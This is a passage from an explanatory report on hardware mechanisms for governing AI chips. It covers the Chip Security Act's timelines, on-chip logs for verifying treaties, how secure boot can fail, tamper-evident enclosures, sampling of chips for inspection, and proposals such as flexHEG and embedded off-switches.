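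The committee's version also gave Commerce more time than the original, as Rehman's comparison shows:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year of enactment |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year of enactment |
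| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year of enactment | Within 2 years of enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030, if at all. The first requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A redesigned root of trust would be very unlikely to qualify, but an audit or a firmware update might. Rehman also complains that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips, or bring them back, before the inspector arrives.

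The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* had already argued that the 2025 bill didn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Supporters reply that the bill is flexible. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, points out that it mandates no particular technology and that on-site audits would suit chips kept offline. On privacy, it says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

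Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, has disputed the claim that the measures are infeasible. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. In an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

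This is one side's recollection of a private conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. It is still plausible, because Nvidia had already built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The association's objection could also be partly right, because a location check for willing customers is much easier to build than one that works on every exported chip when some owners are trying to defeat it.

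In 2025, Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* described Foster's original plan to combine tracking with rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. The committee's bill has no such boot rules, but Foster now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a GPU to verify a licence before it could connect. Like any operating licence, this one would depend on secure boot.

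The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The Chip Security Act was among the bills lawmakers were pressing for.

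Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a slate of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval leaders needed to attach three bills to the defense bill, and that they might release the text within days. As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was not law, and its final wording could still differ from the committee's version.

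### Signed records of what a chip computed

Enforcing export controls mostly requires knowing where a chip is, but enforcing an international agreement on AI might require knowing what the chip has been used for, for example whether a country has trained a larger model than it declared. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this. During training, a chip's firmware would occasionally store a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep a record of the run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a sample of chips, ask the developer to account for them, and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine. A hash that matched nothing in the record would suggest an undeclared run.

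*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification, one of which relies on on-chip records of this kind. The other five are devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In the on-chip layer, chips use secure boot and confidential computing to log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually have the smallest margin of error of the six when a verifier checks a country's claims.

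Secure boot is essential to this layer because firmware writes the log, and altered firmware could leave out a forbidden training run. For the same reason, Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop a protocol that starts from system software the verifier can already check. The protocol would then have to establish which code ran and where the model and data were, even if the operator tried to disguise them. Nobody has solved this. Even if a signed log accurately listed every program that ran, an inspector might still be unsure which of them was a prohibited training run.

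A treaty would also change who has to trust the secure boot hardware. Under export controls, the United States relies on chips that American companies designed, but a treaty might require China to accept logs from those chips and the United States to accept logs from Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues therefore call for open-source secure boot designs that experts have closely vetted, and for a way to scan a finished chip to confirm that it matches its design. They expect that countries may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Even then, the logs would cover only chips that inspectors knew about, so verifiers would need other ways to look for hidden data centres.

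*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are also the least mature. These include meters that count a chip's computations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and Ansari notes that enough chips would have the mechanism about 4 years after that. On that schedule, work that began in January 2027 would give inspectors a usable system between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

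## How secure boot fails and how to judge whether it is strong enough

Operating licences, location checks and signed logs can all fail if the chip's owner gets past secure boot. The harm depends partly on how hard the attack is, whether an update can fix the weakness, and whether a method that works on one chip can be repeated cheaply on thousands more. A regulator can tolerate losing control of a few chips to expensive laboratory work, but not free software that unlocks a whole product line.

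### Causes of failure

| Cause | Consequence | Can an update repair it? | Does one success spread cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in firmware that the manufacturer signed | The chip starts the firmware, and the owner uses the flaw to escape a rule | Yes, on chips that install the fix and refuse the old version | Yes, to every chip that accepts the flawed version |
| Theft or misuse of a signing key | The chip accepts firmware that nobody should have approved | Partly: the manufacturer can retire the key, but only on chips that receive the update | Yes, to every chip that trusts the key |
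| Error in the start-up code in ROM | The owner can bypass the check itself | No | Usually, to every chip with the same ROM |
| Physical interference | One chip skips the check or wrongly passes it | Rarely | Usually not, unless the attack reveals a secret that many chips share |

Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining shows how a manufacturer can undo its own restriction. In February 2021, the company introduced a mechanism that halved the speed at which its new GeForce RTX 3060 graphics cards mined Ethereum. The aim was to leave more cards for gamers, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop users from removing the limit. It also said that going back to an older driver wouldn't help, according to XDA Developers'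 *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

In March, Nvidia itself released a test version of the driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* predicted that miners would keep sharing copies and called the limit "almost irrelevant".

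Nvidia had code without the limit for its own developers, and that code got out without anyone breaking a signature or stealing a key. A company making licensed AI chips would probably need similar test firmware, because its engineers have to run chips before any regulator has issued a licence. If production chips accepted the signature on that firmware, a leak could remove the licensing restrictions on every chip able to load it. Signing test firmware with a separate key that only laboratory chips accept would contain the damage.

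Someone who steals the production key can sign their own firmware. The manufacturer can retire the key, but an owner who wants to use the forged firmware will refuse the update that retires it. The manufacturer can limit the damage in advance by using different keys for different batches of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends this for the keys that sign licences. If a million chips were split equally among ten keys, the theft of one key would expose 100,000 chips.

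An error in ROM is the most expensive to fix, because the manufacturer can correct it only in chips it has not yet made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped almost 4 million data centre GPUs in 2023.

Physical interference usually requires work on each chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that fault injection can make an unprotected chip accept firmware it should reject. Ansari thinks that even a government could not afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. He is probably right about the most delicate laboratory methods, but this is less certain for simpler attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics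 cards for use in AI data centres. Converting a card may be much easier than defeating its start-up check, but an attack that a technician could repeat in an hour might well be profitable on a $30,000 chip.

Ansari considers sabotage before sale the more serious threat from governments, because a back door added during design, manufacturing or packaging would be in every chip of a production run.

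### The record so far

Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best". They list failures to implement secure boot robustly at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia, and on Android devices. Individual researchers with small budgets have several times bypassed leading companies' hardware security. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component for storing keys and measurements, despite its high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. This number shows that flaws are common in such technology, but it doesn't measure how many would help an owner get past secure boot, and it partly depends on how hard people looked for them.

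The iPhone is the main evidence that a company can make secure boot much stronger, even on a product that millions of people own and many have tried to break into. Getting around the iPhone's secure boot, or "jailbreaking", was common in the early and mid-2010s. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose operating system was several years out of date. But Apple's success depends partly on updates, which most phone owners are happy to install, while the owner of a smuggled AI chip has good reason to avoid them.

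Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are as strong. One reason they give is that Nvidia's GPUs lack a hardware security module, a region of the chip that handles only security. Citing a 2022 source, they say the GPUs have the broader-purpose GSP instead. This appears to conflict with the Linux kernel documentation. On Hopper and Blackwell chips, the FSP makes the first check, and the documentation describes it as "a dedicated security processor". Gu and colleagues also treat the FSP and the GSP as separate processors with different jobs.

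The claim that Nvidia has only the GSP is therefore wrong for these two generations. Baker and colleagues' stricter point may still hold, because the FSP also does work other than security. According to the kernel documentation, it answers requests to read or change settings such as memory error correction and the links between GPUs. Each extra job adds code that could contain a mistake. Even a dedicated processor may not be strong enough. Most of the relevant firmware is closed to outsiders, and Gu and colleagues note that the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

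### Matching the protection to the owner

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, they spend little and are very averse to getting caught. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

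A large American cloud company that wants to keep buying chips is probably in the minimally adversarial setting. Today's secure boot may be good enough there if the company installs updates and the manufacturer raises the rollback counter. A country secretly breaking a treaty is in the covertly adversarial setting, where tamper-evident chips and inspections could expose it. A laboratory in China running smuggled chips is in the openly adversarial setting. American inspectors are unlikely to visit, so the chip has to resist the attack or disable itself.

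Chips can move from one setting to another. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Tamper-evident seals would not have exposed this scheme, because the smuggler had no reason to open the chips while inspectors could still visit, and the new owner could have broken the seals without consequence after the chips left Malaysia.

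Ansari nevertheless argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. Ansari divides attackers into companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. For companies and groups, breaking the protection only has to cost more than obeying the rule. If a state breaks it, the tampering has to leave evidence that someone can find later. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material but can't physically stop it.

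This is a sensible standard for a treaty whose members accept inspections. It fits export controls less well, because a buyer barred from having the chips can't get them legally at any price. It will compare the cost of an attack with the cost of going without, which may be far higher than any licence fee. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verifying what chips have done, but that a promise about future use needs hardware that disables the chip when someone tampers with it. By that test, an operating licence needs stronger protection than a signed log.

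### How many chips to inspect

Tamper-evident hardware is useful only if somebody looks at it, but inspectors don't have to look at every chip. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from CNAS or Ansari. Suppose that an owner has altered 5% of the chips in a large fleet, and that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they pick 60 chips at random:

Chance that all 60 are unaltered = 0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

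Chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − 0.046 ≈ 95%

The size of the fleet hardly matters. A sample of 60 works about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand.

The proportion of altered chips matters much more. If the owner has altered only 1%, a sample of 60 has about a 45% chance of including at least one, and inspectors need to sample about 300 chips for a 95% chance. In a fleet of 100,000, that 1% is still 1,000 chips. Detection also depends on how easy the traces are to see. If 5% of chips are altered but inspectors recognise only half of those, the chance that a sample of 60 reveals one falls from 95% to 78%.

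Inspectors must also choose the sample themselves, from a complete list of the owner's chips. Otherwise, an owner could pass every inspection by keeping the altered chips in another building.

### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to pay outsiders to attack the hardware. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to test their products. Intel said its own staff had found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. Nvidia had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000. That is small compared with the value of a serious flaw, since one that unlocked 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would free $300 million worth of hardware. CNAS wants a US cybersecurity agency to run testing and bounty programmes, in addition to the public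 prize CNAS proposed for flaws in current chips.

Testing by determined outsiders can improve even a highly rated product. IBM's 4758 security module was the first commercial device to pass an evaluation at the US government's highest level of tamper resistance at the time. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson recounts working with his students to attack it from 2000 to 2005. IBM's later 4765 module was much the same but fixed some of the bugs they had found. For AI chips, testing is most valuable before manufacture, while the company can still change the ROM. Once chips are in use, a regulator may only be able to use the results to decide how little to trust them.

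Enclosures are meant to protect chips from physical tampering. A fine electrical mesh around a chip or server can detect an attempt to open it, then wipe the chip's keys or permanently disable the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out several difficulties. Much of the existing research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. The enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure can also keep technicians from repairing faulty parts, and some designs stop protecting the chip when they lose power, for example during shipping.

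False alarms could be expensive too. Suppose each enclosure in a cluster of 10,000 chips gives one false alarm every ten years. The operator would face about 1,000 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed a $30,000 chip, the operator would lose $30 million a year, a tenth of what the chips cost. A tamper-evident enclosure that only records the alarm avoids this loss, but leaves the chip usable after a real attack.

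Open-source roots of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, let outsiders study the design of the hardware that makes the first check, though an open design can still contain mistakes. Open designs also attract testing. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees described a hardware security laboratory that does about 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to respond.

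Putting a new root of trust into AI chips would also take years. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. They guess that buyers would normally accept a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, called flexHEG, that moves supervision from the AI chip to a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, monitoring the data and instructions that pass in both directions. The processor and the chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes their keys if someone breaks in. The guarantee processor could also block the AI chip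 unless the owner installed firmware updates regularly, perhaps every three months, so that owners couldn't keep flawed firmware indefinitely.

The guarantee processor would still have to check its own firmware, so flexHEG still needs secure boot. It moves the critical check to a simpler chip, ideally an open-source one, whose designers can put security ahead of speed. Ansari objects that this chip becomes a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all the data through it would slow the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, possibly by replacing a network component on existing hardware. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG as plausible but without a working prototype.

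Petrie's embedded off-switches would spread the licence check across the AI chip. Thousands of small circuits would each control an essential operation, such as addition or routing data, and each would stop working without a current licence. The circuits would check licences themselves, so changing the chip's firmware wouldn't disable them. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits alongside. Petrie estimates that each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

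Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against electrical disturbance and attacks that extract secrets by measuring power use. Theft of secrets is a smaller concern in Petrie's main design, because its circuits hold only a public key. Space is also unlikely to be decisive, because circuits four times as large would still need only about 2% of the H100's transistors.

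A more serious problem is that the same design is copied thousands of times, so a logical error in one circuit would be in all of them, and no update could remove it. Petrie therefore suggests mixing designs that use different kinds of cryptography. The public keys are also fixed in the silicon, so the chip could never switch to a new licence key if the old one were stolen. Finally, each circuit needs its own licence. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two licences per circuit per day, which would require 2 billion licences a day.

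Monitoring devices outside the chip depend much less on secure boot. Inspectors could compare the owner's account of what the chips were doing with readings from power sensors and from network taps, which intercept traffic and are among Baker and colleagues' six layers. Some of these devices would work with existing chips, and a flaw in one would mean replacing a fairly simple device instead of a $30,000 GPU. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes a system that relies on network taps by default and doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chips. In principle, it could be built from existing components.

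These devices are less precise because they infer what a chip is doing from the outside. Baker and colleagues expect them to suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. Narrow margins of error might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Taps that captured all the traffic between chips would also require changes to the networking hardware beside them, and encrypted traffic would be of little use unless the owner shared the key. MIRI's design depends on guards and inspections to keep the devices correctly connected, which is possible in a data centre that has agreed to monitoring but not in one that a smuggler has kept secret.
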